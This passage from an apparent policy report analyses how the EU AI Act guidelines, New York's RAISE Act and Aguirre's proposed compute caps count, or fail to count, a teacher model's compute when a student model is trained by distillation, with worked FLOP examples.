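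A model can also learn from another model indirectly. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines Lab pre-trained its Inkling model independently, then began fine-tuning it on data from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's outputs, Inkling learned indirectly from Claude. A rule that counted the training compute of every direct and indirect teacher would then add Claude's to Inkling's total, even though Inkling's American developer had used only a Chinese model.

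The best evidence about these links often belongs to a competitor of the accused company. Anthropic, for example, holds the records of Claude's use and has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals. Government agencies can also get the details wrong. A regulator who relied on the advisory's list would count models that did not yet exist against the original R1. To check a claimed link properly, a regulator would need both the teacher's records, which in these campaigns are mostly in the United States, and the student's training data, which is mostly in China.

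## The European Union's rule for counting generated training data

Under the European Commission's guidelines for the AI Act, a developer counts the compute that a teacher model uses to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission therefore mostly avoids having to identify the teacher, which a regulator would need to do to count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

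### The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and classes it as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that the presumption is wrong. According to the Commission's FAQ, it can also designate a model below the threshold that matches the leading models in what it can do or in how much impact it has. The Commission could use this power on a distilled student that is much more capable than its training compute suggests, although a student well behind the best models would have to qualify by its impact.

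Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the total includes compute used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is data that a model generates, so it includes a teacher's reasoning traces and trajectories. The recital does not mention teachers or distillation.

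The European Commission set out the details in July 2025, in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes the 2026 amendments, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems and added prohibitions. None of the amendments concerns how developers count compute.

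### What goes into the total

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10²³ FLOP threshold, which helps to identify general-purpose models, a developer counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table shows how the annex applies that rule.

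| Use of compute | Counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges in or starts from | Yes |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No |
| Training a "parent model" (a teacher) used in distillation | No |
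| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in RL | No |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | No |
| Research and failed data experiments that only teach people something | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count all 100. The Commission reasons that the developer could not have selected the 10 without generating the rest.

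The exclusion for teachers applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so it also covers self-distillation. The Commission may have added this wording to prevent double counting, because a model that learns from its own outputs already carries its earlier training in its weights. But the exclusion also helps a developer who trains a fresh student in every round of self-distillation, as in the earlier ten-round example, because the earlier rounds are not counted in the total.

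Under these rules, a student model's compute total includes the pre-training of the weights it started from, but not the pre-training of the teacher that generated its training text. The total for DeepSeek's 7B student, which started from Qwen weights, would include Alibaba's pre-training of those weights but not the teacher's pre-training.

Developers who distil into another company's model may have no duties. According to the FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it only has to document the modification. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 7B student took less than a thousandth of the original compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that the one-third test applies only to outside companies. If the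 original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the training takes.

### The running example

In the opening example, a teacher with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 billion tokens of trajectories for an 8B student pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The table gives the student's total compute under the Commission's rule and shows the teacher's training compute for comparison.

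| Case | Generation compute counted (FLOP) | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Private trajectories, all kept | 2 × 10²¹ | 7.22 × 10²³ |
| Private trajectories, nine of ten discarded | 2 × 10²² | 7.40 × 10²³ |
| Published trajectories | 0 | 7.20 × 10²³ |
| Private trajectories, all kept, if the teacher's training also counted | 2 × 10²¹ | 1.007 × 10²⁶ |

Discarding nine of every ten trajectories raises the student's total compute by only 2.5%. In the first three cases, that total is about 7% of the EU's threshold. Leaving out the teacher's tokens would put the estimate outside the Commission's 30% margin only if the teacher generated more than a trillion of them.

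Generation compute matters more when a teacher also writes the pre-training text. If this teacher wrote all 15 trillion tokens, generating them would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times as much as training the student on them. The student's total would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the threshold. It would exceed the threshold if the developer discarded more than about two thirds of what the teacher wrote to arrive at those 15 trillion tokens.

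The rule can therefore affect a developer that generates text on the scale of pre-training and filters it heavily. It has almost no effect on the small sets of traces and trajectories used to train the students in s1 and SWE-smith.

### Whether generated data should count

In their study for the Commission, Erben and colleagues recommended excluding most of the compute used to generate training data. Their test counts a computation only if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state, as AlphaGo Zero's self-play games did. The test would exclude the compute a teacher model uses to write trajectories in advance, because the teacher works without reference to the student and any other developer could train on the results too.

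Erben and colleagues compare this kind of data to text written by people, which adds nothing to a model's compute until the model trains on it. They also want companies that generate data and companies that buy it to be treated the same. Auditors would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic and which model wrote them. Even if they knew the model, the compute per example would depend on how many samples the developer rejected. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 names synthetic data generation, which weighs against leaving it out of the count, and the Commission followed the recital.

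The comparison with human writing is less convincing when a student learns a skill that took a great deal of compute to produce. But most of that compute went into training the teacher. The Commission leaves out the teacher's training and counts the compute used to generate the data, which is a poorer measure of the skill passed on. Generation compute mainly reflects how much the teacher wrote, and the s1 experiment showed that this is a poor guide to what the student gained.

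*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asks the Commission to drop the requirement because of the work involved. It argues that a whole synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training mix, and that it is "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute used to generate the parts that do.

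The Commission removed some of this difficulty by counting discarded samples. A developer that runs its own teacher can log the chip-hours it uses for generation without tracing which samples it kept. Estimating the compute is harder when another company owns the teacher and keeps its size secret, but an error there rarely matters. In the running example, the developer could underestimate the teacher's size by a factor of 100 and still stay within the 30% margin. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests estimating the compute behind purchased outputs from context and the market price of compute.

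The exclusion for failed experiments may cause more trouble. A developer who keeps one sample in 100 has to count all 100, while one who discards the whole batch as a failed experiment counts none. Real projects often fall between these cases. A developer might generate a large batch, find that most of it is bad, fix the instructions and generate another. Whether the first batch counts could depend on whether the developer kept a few samples from it.

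Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, covers neither synthetic data nor distillation. It recommends leaving discarded versions of a model out of the compute count, on the grounds that no information from them explicitly enters the final model. One could argue the same for discarded samples, although the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. The Forum also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. In the running example, generation compute is 0.3% of the student's total, or 2.7% if nine of ten trajectories are discarded, so a developer following the Forum's guidance could ignore it in both cases. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked about them.

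### How teachers came to be excluded

In April 2025, the Commission published a draft for consultation, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). The draft mentions neither teacher models nor distillation. Casper and colleagues nevertheless cite it as supporting the inclusion of teacher models used for distillation, which would suggest that the Commission later changed its mind.

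The draft said that developers should count activities "directly feeding into the training of the model", and gave synthetic data generation as the example. One could stretch this to cover training the model that generated the data, but the draft's instructions for synthetic data deal only with the compute used to generate it. They let a developer use reasonable estimates if the data came from someone else's model or if the developer didn't know how many samples the seller had rejected. The draft therefore left open whether developers should count the compute used to train the generating model, and the final text settled this.

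The Commission did not explain in the annex why it exempted the training of teacher models, although it gave a reason for exempting public data. Two practical problems probably played a part. A developer that buys a teacher's outputs usually can't find out how much compute trained the teacher. Erben and colleagues, who were among the experts advising the Commission, had also pointed out that there is no reliable way to decide how much of that compute to count.

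Casper and colleagues call the omission of teacher models the "distillation loophole" and argue that a standard with this gap may be of little use. The EU's rule still addresses part of the complaint about uncounted compute in Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, because it includes private synthetic data.

### Data that anyone can download

The April draft had no exemption for public data. The Commission added one in July because published synthetic data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". That reasoning makes sense for a developer who collects web pages and can't tell which ones a model wrote.

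It makes less sense when developers publish their own data, because they know exactly which text their models generated. Suppose the teacher in the running example writes 150 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best 15 trillion as the student's pre-training text. Generating all 150 trillion takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the student at about three times the threshold. If the developer then puts the data online, the student's total could fall to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, although the student would be the same.

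The annex does not make clear how far the total falls. The Commission counts the compute used on discarded samples as part of producing the ones a developer keeps, so publishing only the best tenth might exempt all the generation compute. But the unpublished 135 trillion tokens might still count as private data, which would leave the student well above the threshold, at about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The annex also does not specify how long the data must stay online, under what licence, or whether the developer must publish it before training begins.

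Publishing would give competitors the same data, which should deter many companies, but a developer that already releases its models and datasets openly would lose little. The exemption also applies regardless of how the data became public. A company that buys private transcripts of Claude's answers would have to count the compute that generated them, but a company that downloads the same transcripts from a public website would not.

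Casper and colleagues also favour exempting open resources, partly because the records of who made them are often unreliable. They add that anyone can use such resources without effort, so the resources set a minimum level of capability for everybody. But they suggest that regulators might still count the compute behind a resource if the developer itself released it shortly before starting on a new model, for instance within the previous six months. Their definition of a developer includes formal partners, which would stop two partnered companies from publishing data for each other, but would not catch companies that did so without a formal agreement.

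For small sets of trajectories, none of this changes much. Publishing the original 10 billion tokens would lower the student's total by 0.3%.

### Teachers that score or train alongside the student

In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores each token. The annex does not mention this method, but the compute used for scoring very likely counts. The Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the scores determine how the student's parameters change. The exclusions for teachers and reward models cover only the compute used to train them. A developer could hardly exclude the scoring as a diagnostic test, because its purpose is to improve the student.

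Erben and colleagues would also count it. They list distillation from a teacher's probabilities among the processes that depend on the model's current state, and say that only the compute used to run a frozen teacher should count. Under their test, a teacher's compute would count when the teacher scored the student's text but not when it wrote trajectories in advance, even if both tasks took the same number of FLOP. The Commission's rule treats the two tasks alike as long as the trajectories are private.

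If the student in the running example wrote 10 billion tokens for the teacher to score, the compute would be:

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Student writes its attempts | 2 × (8 billion) × (10 billion) | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Teacher scores them | 2 × (100 billion) × (10 billion) | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Student trains on the scores | 6 × (8 billion) × (10 billion) | 4.8 × 10²⁰ |

Together with pre-training, this comes to 7.23 × 10²³ FLOP, almost the same as with written trajectories.

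The same reasoning applies when a teacher grades whole answers, as Claude did for DeepSeek. The compute used for grading would count, but the compute used to train Claude would not.

The rule makes a much larger difference when a developer combines several specialist models into one. Suppose a base model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the developer makes seven specialists from it, each with another 8 × 10²³ FLOP of RL. If the developer merges the specialists' weights, all of their training counts, and the total is 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. If the developer instead uses on-policy distillation to train a fresh copy of the base model from the specialists, the specialists are parent models, and their 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL doesn't count. The resulting model's total would be little more than half the threshold.

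Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds push developers towards techniques that keep the compute count low, and could discourage useful ones, such as merging. Several developers already combined specialist models by distillation in 2026 for technical reasons. The Commission's rule gives a company near the threshold a legal reason to do the same.

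## New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature took a simpler approach than the European Commission. It passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Under that version, a model distilled from a large enough teacher had the same legal status as its teacher, and its developer had the same duties. The law did not count any of the teacher's compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, does not mention distillation.

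### The clause as passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) gave two ways for a model to qualify as a "frontier model":

- (a) its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a compute cost of over $100 million; or
- (b) it was "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" of type (a), at a compute cost of over $5 million.

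The law defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Toner (2026) noted in Senate testimony that developers now often use distillation to create synthetic training data. Because the definition extended to a model's output, it covered this practice, including training on trajectories.

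The duties applied to "large developers", those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Before deploying a frontier model, they had to write and publish a safety protocol. They also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

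Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, called the clause largely a response to DeepSeek in *The RAISE Act*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that without it, a company could train on a frontier model's outputs and build something similarly capable while staying below 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the clause, he explained, a company could become a large developer by training either one enormous model or 20 distilled models at $5 million each. *NY state has a new frontier model bill quick takes*, a post from the day Bores introduced the bill, called the coverage of distillation the bill's biggest difference from earlier bills in the style of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024.

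An earlier version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, set no minimum cost for distilled models in this clause. The $5 million test applied to the developer, who had to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than that. Any company that met both this test and the $100 million test would have owed duties for every student model it distilled from a type (a) model, however little the student cost. The final version applied the $5 million test to each distilled model.

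If a student model inherits its teacher's status, nobody has to convert the student's ability into a share of the teacher's compute, which is the problem Erben and colleagues could not solve. A regulator needs to know only which model the teacher was and whether it qualified. This rule works for a threshold, but under a cap it would ban the student outright.

### The clause applied to actual students

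The law valued compute at average US cloud prices when training began. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, $5.6 million and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, imply a price of about $1.7 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. At that price, training the teacher in the running example cost about $170 million. The table assumes the teacher's training took slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP, because a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ FLOP would not have qualified.

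| Model | Compute cost | Covered by the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| The 8B student in the running example | $1.2 million | No, below the cost floor |
| An existing open 8B model, fine-tuned on the same trajectories | $800 | No, below the cost floor |
| A 70B student, pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on the trajectories | $11 million | Yes, if its capabilities are similar to the teacher's |
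| A 40B model, pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens and then distilled only from the 70B student | $6 million | No, its teacher is not a type (a) model |
| DeepSeek's students of R1 | Any | No, R1 took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP |

Even the 70B student might have fallen outside the clause, because the law counted only the compute for a model's "final training run" and did not define the phrase. Bores described the $5 million as money spent on the distillation process itself. If a court had read the law that way and excluded pre-training, the student's counted cost would have been about $7,000. To reach the $5 million floor, its developer would have had to fine-tune it on about 7 trillion tokens, 700 times as many as in the example.

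Even on the more generous reading, the clause exempts the student models that matter most under a compute cap. At DeepSeek's price, $5 million buys about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Every model that complied with the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty would cost $1.7 million or less, so the clause would have covered none of them. Pre-training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model large enough to make a strong coding agent today, would have cost about $1.1 million. The floor spared small developers, as intended, but a student's training cost is a poor guide to what it learned from its teacher.

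The clause would also have missed a company with DeepSeek's published costs. V3 cost $5.6 million, just over the $5 million floor, but a company that spent that much on each distilled model would have become a large developer only with its eighteenth. Bores wanted the clause to cover future models like DeepSeek's, but he acknowledged that it might not cover the one that had caught everyone's attention, because he believed that its teacher, OpenAI's o1, had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

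Opponents exaggerated the clause's reach. *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses away*, a campaign page by the AI Alliance, warned that the law would regulate developers who spent more than $5 million on a distilled model. It left out the requirement to have spent $100 million in total. The AI Alliance is a group of more than 190 companies and institutions. The clause would have mattered most to companies that had trained a frontier model themselves. They already counted as large developers, and would have owed the same duties for each smaller model they spent more than $5 million distilling from it.

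### Gaps in the definition

The teacher's status passed down only one generation, because the teacher had to qualify by its own training compute. Regulators therefore didn't have to trace long chains, such as a possible one from Claude through Kimi K2.5 to Inkling. But developers could easily avoid the clause by distilling a frontier model into a medium-sized one and training the final product only on the medium-sized model's outputs, though the extra step might lose some skill.

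Several other kinds of training probably fell outside the definition:

- When a teacher only grades a student's answers, as Claude did for DeepSeek, the student learns by RL, which is not usually considered supervised learning. On-policy distillation is harder to classify, because the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.
- Self-distillation doesn't involve a larger model. The law also gave no measure of size, so it was unclear whether to compare total or active parameters, and the owners of closed models often publish neither.
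- A student may match its teacher at one kind of task only. SWE-smith's student came much closer to Claude on Python bugs than on bugs in other languages, and the law had no test for whether that made their capabilities "similar".

The definition was very broad in another respect. It set no minimum amount of teacher output and did not require intent. A developer who spent more than $5 million training a model on web pages might have met the definition by accident if the pages contained a frontier model's answers and the resulting model was similarly capable.

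The dollar tests would also have weakened as compute became cheaper. If the price of compute fell by more than about 41%, a new teacher trained with just over 10²⁶ FLOP would cost less than $100 million. Neither the teacher nor any of its students would then count as a frontier model.

### How the clause disappeared

A New York governor can sign a bill after lawmakers agree to change it later through a chapter amendment. In December 2025, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul had proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with language nearly identical to SB 53, California's law on frontier models. According to City & State (2025), the final agreement kept the California law as its base and added a few stricter provisions.

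The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S8828, repealed the 2025 text and replaced it. The enacted definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), contain neither the word "distillation" nor a $5 million test. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also says that the amendment removed the clause. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026), a copy checked in mid-November, shows no later revision. Some earlier commentary is therefore wrong about the clause, including a National Law Review article that said the definition would still include distilled models after the amendment.

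The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original law was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, or about 19 March 2026, so the clause was in force for eight days at most.

Hochul gave no public reason for dropping the clause. In a memorandum quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A longer extract in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) covers safety frameworks and incident reports but not distillation. The legislature's findings in S8828 do not mention distillation either. The clause was most likely dropped because California's text, which replaced the whole bill, had nothing like it.

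Industry pressure may have contributed. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's other sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that he and his colleagues "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. The AI Alliance had argued that the law would put distillation at risk, because developers of open models would have to assess the dangers of any smaller model distilled from theirs. The argument was partly right, since the 2025 law required large developers to describe how they tested whether someone could use a frontier model to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of serious harm. Costly distilled models counted as frontier models. But the test had to cover only that risk, and the law did not make developers responsible for everything a distilled model might do.

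An anonymous source quoted by Lapowsky (2025) in the online publication Transformer said of the change, "They just let China off the hook", but that overstates what the clause would have achieved. A Chinese distiller would have had to train many costly models before the law applied to it, and it would have been hard to prove which teacher the company had used.

### What the new definition counts

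New York now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This total is tied to a model's weights, so the count starts at zero for a student model trained from newly initialized weights.

The running example's 8B student therefore counts as a 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP model, which is less than 1% of the threshold, and the 70B student is at about 6%. Neither total includes the teacher's training compute. The definition also does not mention the compute a teacher uses to generate data. The EU counts that compute when the data is private.

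The law is less clear about developers who fine-tune someone else's open frontier model. The modified model's total compute would include the original training, but the law defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute on the model. A developer who only adds a round of distillation that uses little compute therefore seems to be exempt. DWT says companies that only build applications on other companies' models are not covered, while Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies.

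The amended law puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that earned billions from distilled models trained below that threshold would have no duties under the law, even if the models were as capable as their teachers.

California treats distillation the same way. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the two states use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and Cooley describes New York's new definition as a nearly word-for-word copy of California's.

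Congress may adopt the same approach nationally. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. The bill also sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later training of a preceding model, but not the training of a separate teacher. It replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification", which it defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. Including such a change in a compute total is odd, because releasing weights takes no training compute.

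The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If distillation made models well below 10²⁶ FLOP dangerous, officials could not lower the threshold to cover them. New York's law is slightly more flexible. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, and from 2028 it must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that can recommend changes to the law, which could include restoring a distillation clause. But the FRONTIER Act would override the RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a commentary on the bill. If Congress passed it, restoring the clause in New York might have no effect.

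## The Keep the Future Human rule: charging the teacher's training to the student

In Keep the Future Human, an essay published in 2025 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre proposes hard caps on the compute used for every AI model. He would include in a model's total the compute used to train any larger model that taught it. New York's amended law and the European Commission's guidelines both leave the teacher's training out of the student's total.

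### The two caps

Aguirre had already called for a permanent limit on training compute in *Close the Gates* (2023), an earlier version of *Keep the Future Human*. The later essay's policy chapter, *How to not build AGI*, gives starting limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. No model's training had used 10²⁷ FLOP when he wrote the chapter. The limit for running a model is roughly the combined top speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

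The caps are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, which Aguirre thinks nobody could control. He chose compute because inspectors can measure it and because very few companies make the chips. But he calls it a blunt tool and says only a quite low cap would be likely to prevent dangerous human-level AI. To prevent such AI, he relies mainly on licensing and strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. Developers would have to report every model above 10²⁵ FLOP. They could avoid strict liability for models below a further threshold, which he would set at least ten times lower than the caps.

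In the running example, counting the teacher's compute would raise the 8B student's total from 7.2 × 10²³ to 1.007 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Aguirre's cap would allow the student at either total, because even the larger one is only a tenth of the cap. At the smaller total, the student would need no report and could qualify for the liability exemption. At the larger total, its developer would have to report it, and it would narrowly miss the exemption even at the highest threshold Aguirre allows. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, the student would be banned if its total included the teacher's compute.

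The speed limit also gives developers a reason to distil. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the 8B student could generate 12.5 times as many tokens per second as its teacher.

### Counting everything that could have changed the model

In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre counts compute using a "compute causal graph", the set of all digital computations that could have changed a model's output if their results had been different. An earlier computation counts even if it is unclear whether it made a difference. A model's training compute is everything in its graph, including the preparation of its data. When another model produced some of that data, the count continues back through that model's own training and stops only where a person has significantly changed the material.

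A distilled model's total therefore includes the training of the larger model "used to provide synthetic data or other training input". Aguirre gives this as an example of the definition and does not argue for it separately.

The definition avoids double counting when a teacher and student share a base model, as DeepSeek's R1 and V3 do, because a set contains each computation only once, however many paths lead from it to the student. The definition would also cover the ten-round chain of self-distillation described earlier, even if the developer trained a new student each round.

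Other consequences are harder to accept. If an AI model wrote part of the training program, a literal reading of the rule would count that model's training compute too. Aguirre does not define a significant human change, so a company might pay people to edit a teacher's trajectories and argue that the teacher no longer counts. He excludes trial models that people decide to discard, but if a program picked the best of several models, the others would seem to count, because different results from them could have changed the choice.

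Aguirre also describes the cap in two ways. His example law applies the 10²⁷ FLOP limit to training, but the policy chapter applies it to the "total compute going into any AI model output". The second version would cover a small agent that uses tools written by a strong model, as in AgentDistill, even if the agent never trained on that model's text.

### What distillation saves

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested how much of distillation's compute saving remains when the teacher's compute is counted as well as the student's. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned by matching a teacher's next-token probabilities throughout pre-training. The researchers then fitted formulas that predicted each student's error on new text to within about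 1%.

Their cost formula, simplified with the usual counting rules, is

total ≈ 6 × Nₛ × Dₛ + a × 2 × Nₜ × Dₛ + b × 6 × Nₜ × Dₜ

Nₛ and Nₜ are the numbers of parameters in the student and teacher, and Dₛ and Dₜ are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for the teacher's scoring of the student's text, and the third is for training the teacher. The constants a and b range from 0, which leaves a term out, to 1, which counts it in full, so each attribution rule is a choice of a and b. The table compares distillation with ordinary training for a student of the same size and the same total compute.

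| What the total includes | a | b | Can distillation give a better student? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 0 | 0 | Yes, up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size |
| Plus the teacher's scoring | 1 | 0 | Yes, up to such a level |
| Plus the teacher's training, with stored scores | 0 | 1 | No |
| Plus both | 1 | 1 | No |

Distillation therefore saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as teaching more students or serving customers. Busbridge and colleagues say this is expected, since otherwise training a teacher first would beat learning directly from the data. When a student seems to have needed unusually little compute, the compute used to train its teacher accounts for the difference.

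This is the best quantitative evidence for charging the teacher's training to the student. If a cap counted that training in full, distillation would no longer produce a better pre-trained model than ordinary training under the same cap. Developers would have a strong reason to distil from existing large models if the cap ignored it.

The result may not apply to agents. Busbridge and colleagues measured how well models predict web text, whereas agents usually learn from trajectories after pre-training. Small models have also struggled to learn reasoning through RL alone, so a teacher might help them enough to justify all the compute used to train it.

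The same experiments make a full charge look crude. The teacher affected a student's error only through its own error. Two equally good teachers would therefore produce equally good students even if one had used twice the compute, but a full charge would penalise that teacher's student. Improving the teacher also helped students only up to a point, and then made them worse because they could no longer imitate it well. A full charge would assign these less skilled students a higher compute total.

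### Why leave the teacher in

Epoch AI says that a teacher's compute largely determines what its student can learn, and that distillation is becoming standard practice at leading companies. Meta, for example, distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. If most models learn this way, counting only the student's training compute will leave out more and more of the compute that produced its skill.

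Casper and colleagues are more worried that developers will game a narrow rule by moving work into whatever it exempts. They would therefore count everything a project spends, including the training of a teacher. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million left out R1. They conclude that the true cost was much greater, but figures that DeepSeek published later weaken the example, because R1's own training added only about 5% to the cost of the base model it shares with V3. Counting the teacher's training still matters when the teacher is much larger than the student and has a separate base model.

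*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a more deliberate trick, in which a company trains an "incognito" teacher above a threshold, never releases it, and sells only students trained below the threshold. Busbridge and colleagues' results suggest this would waste compute if the company wanted only one student, but could be worthwhile across a whole product line. Under a cap, training the teacher would itself be illegal, but a company could still use a teacher it had trained before the cap or in a country without a cap.

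Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. A law could cover every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, as New York's original clause would roughly have done if it had not also included tests of cost and capability. Or it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, on the assumption that distillation cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of ten.

The evidence for a tenfold saving in compute is thin. Several of Pistillo and Villalobos's examples show only that a student was much smaller than its teacher, not that the two were equally capable. In the language-model comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. A nearly tenfold saving comes from RL agents that learned with the help of several specialist teachers. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to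 measure such savings.

### One teacher, many students

Suppose 1,000 developers each train a student like the one in the running example on the same trajectories. The teacher and the students together use about 8.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under full attribution, the students' official totals add up to about 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 120 times the compute actually used.

A cap applies to one model at a time, and each student benefits from the whole teacher no matter how many other students do, so it makes sense to count the teacher's training in full for every student. Counting it repeatedly would be absurd in a national budget of compute. Regulators already accept repeated counting when models share weights. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, one public website listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. The EU's total for each version would include the training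 of the original Llama.

The comparison with shared weights is imperfect, though, because a modified Llama starts with everything the original learned, while a student gets from its teacher only what the outputs convey. Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total is therefore easier to defend as an upper limit than as an estimate.

### Long chains and text from the web

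Teachers have teachers too, and counting back through every ancestor could require records from companies that no longer exist or never kept any.

A regulator enforcing a cap rarely needs a student's full history, because one ancestor above the cap is enough to put the student over it, and small ancestors hardly change the total. The exception is a long line of models that are each below the cap. If every generation used 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the fifth would reach the cap of 10²⁴, and no later model could legally learn from it. The developer would have to start a new line from human-written material. This would stop capabilities from building up through repeated self-distillation, but it would also stop the ordinary practice of using last year's model to clean this year's data.

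Web pages are a bigger problem because many contain text written by language models, as DeepSeek found in its own pre-training data. Aguirre's rule counts anything that could have made a difference, so it might add the training compute of several of the largest existing models to the total for almost any model trained on recent web text.

The rule would have to depend on intent, and cover developers who deliberately collected a model's outputs to train on. Exempting teachers that supplied only a tiny part of the training text would exempt s1's teacher, even though s1 gained a lot from a thousand examples, a minute fraction of its base model's pre-training data. A limit low enough to cover s1 would also cover models trained on stray chatbot answers from the web.

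The exemption for open resources that Casper and colleagues favour would cover web text. But it would also cover open-weight models released by others, so a developer could download the 10²⁶ FLOP teacher, generate trajectories privately and count none of the compute used to train it. That may be reasonable for a threshold meant to identify the companies doing the most advanced work, but under a cap it would exempt the teachers that are easiest to use.

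### Teachers that nobody declares

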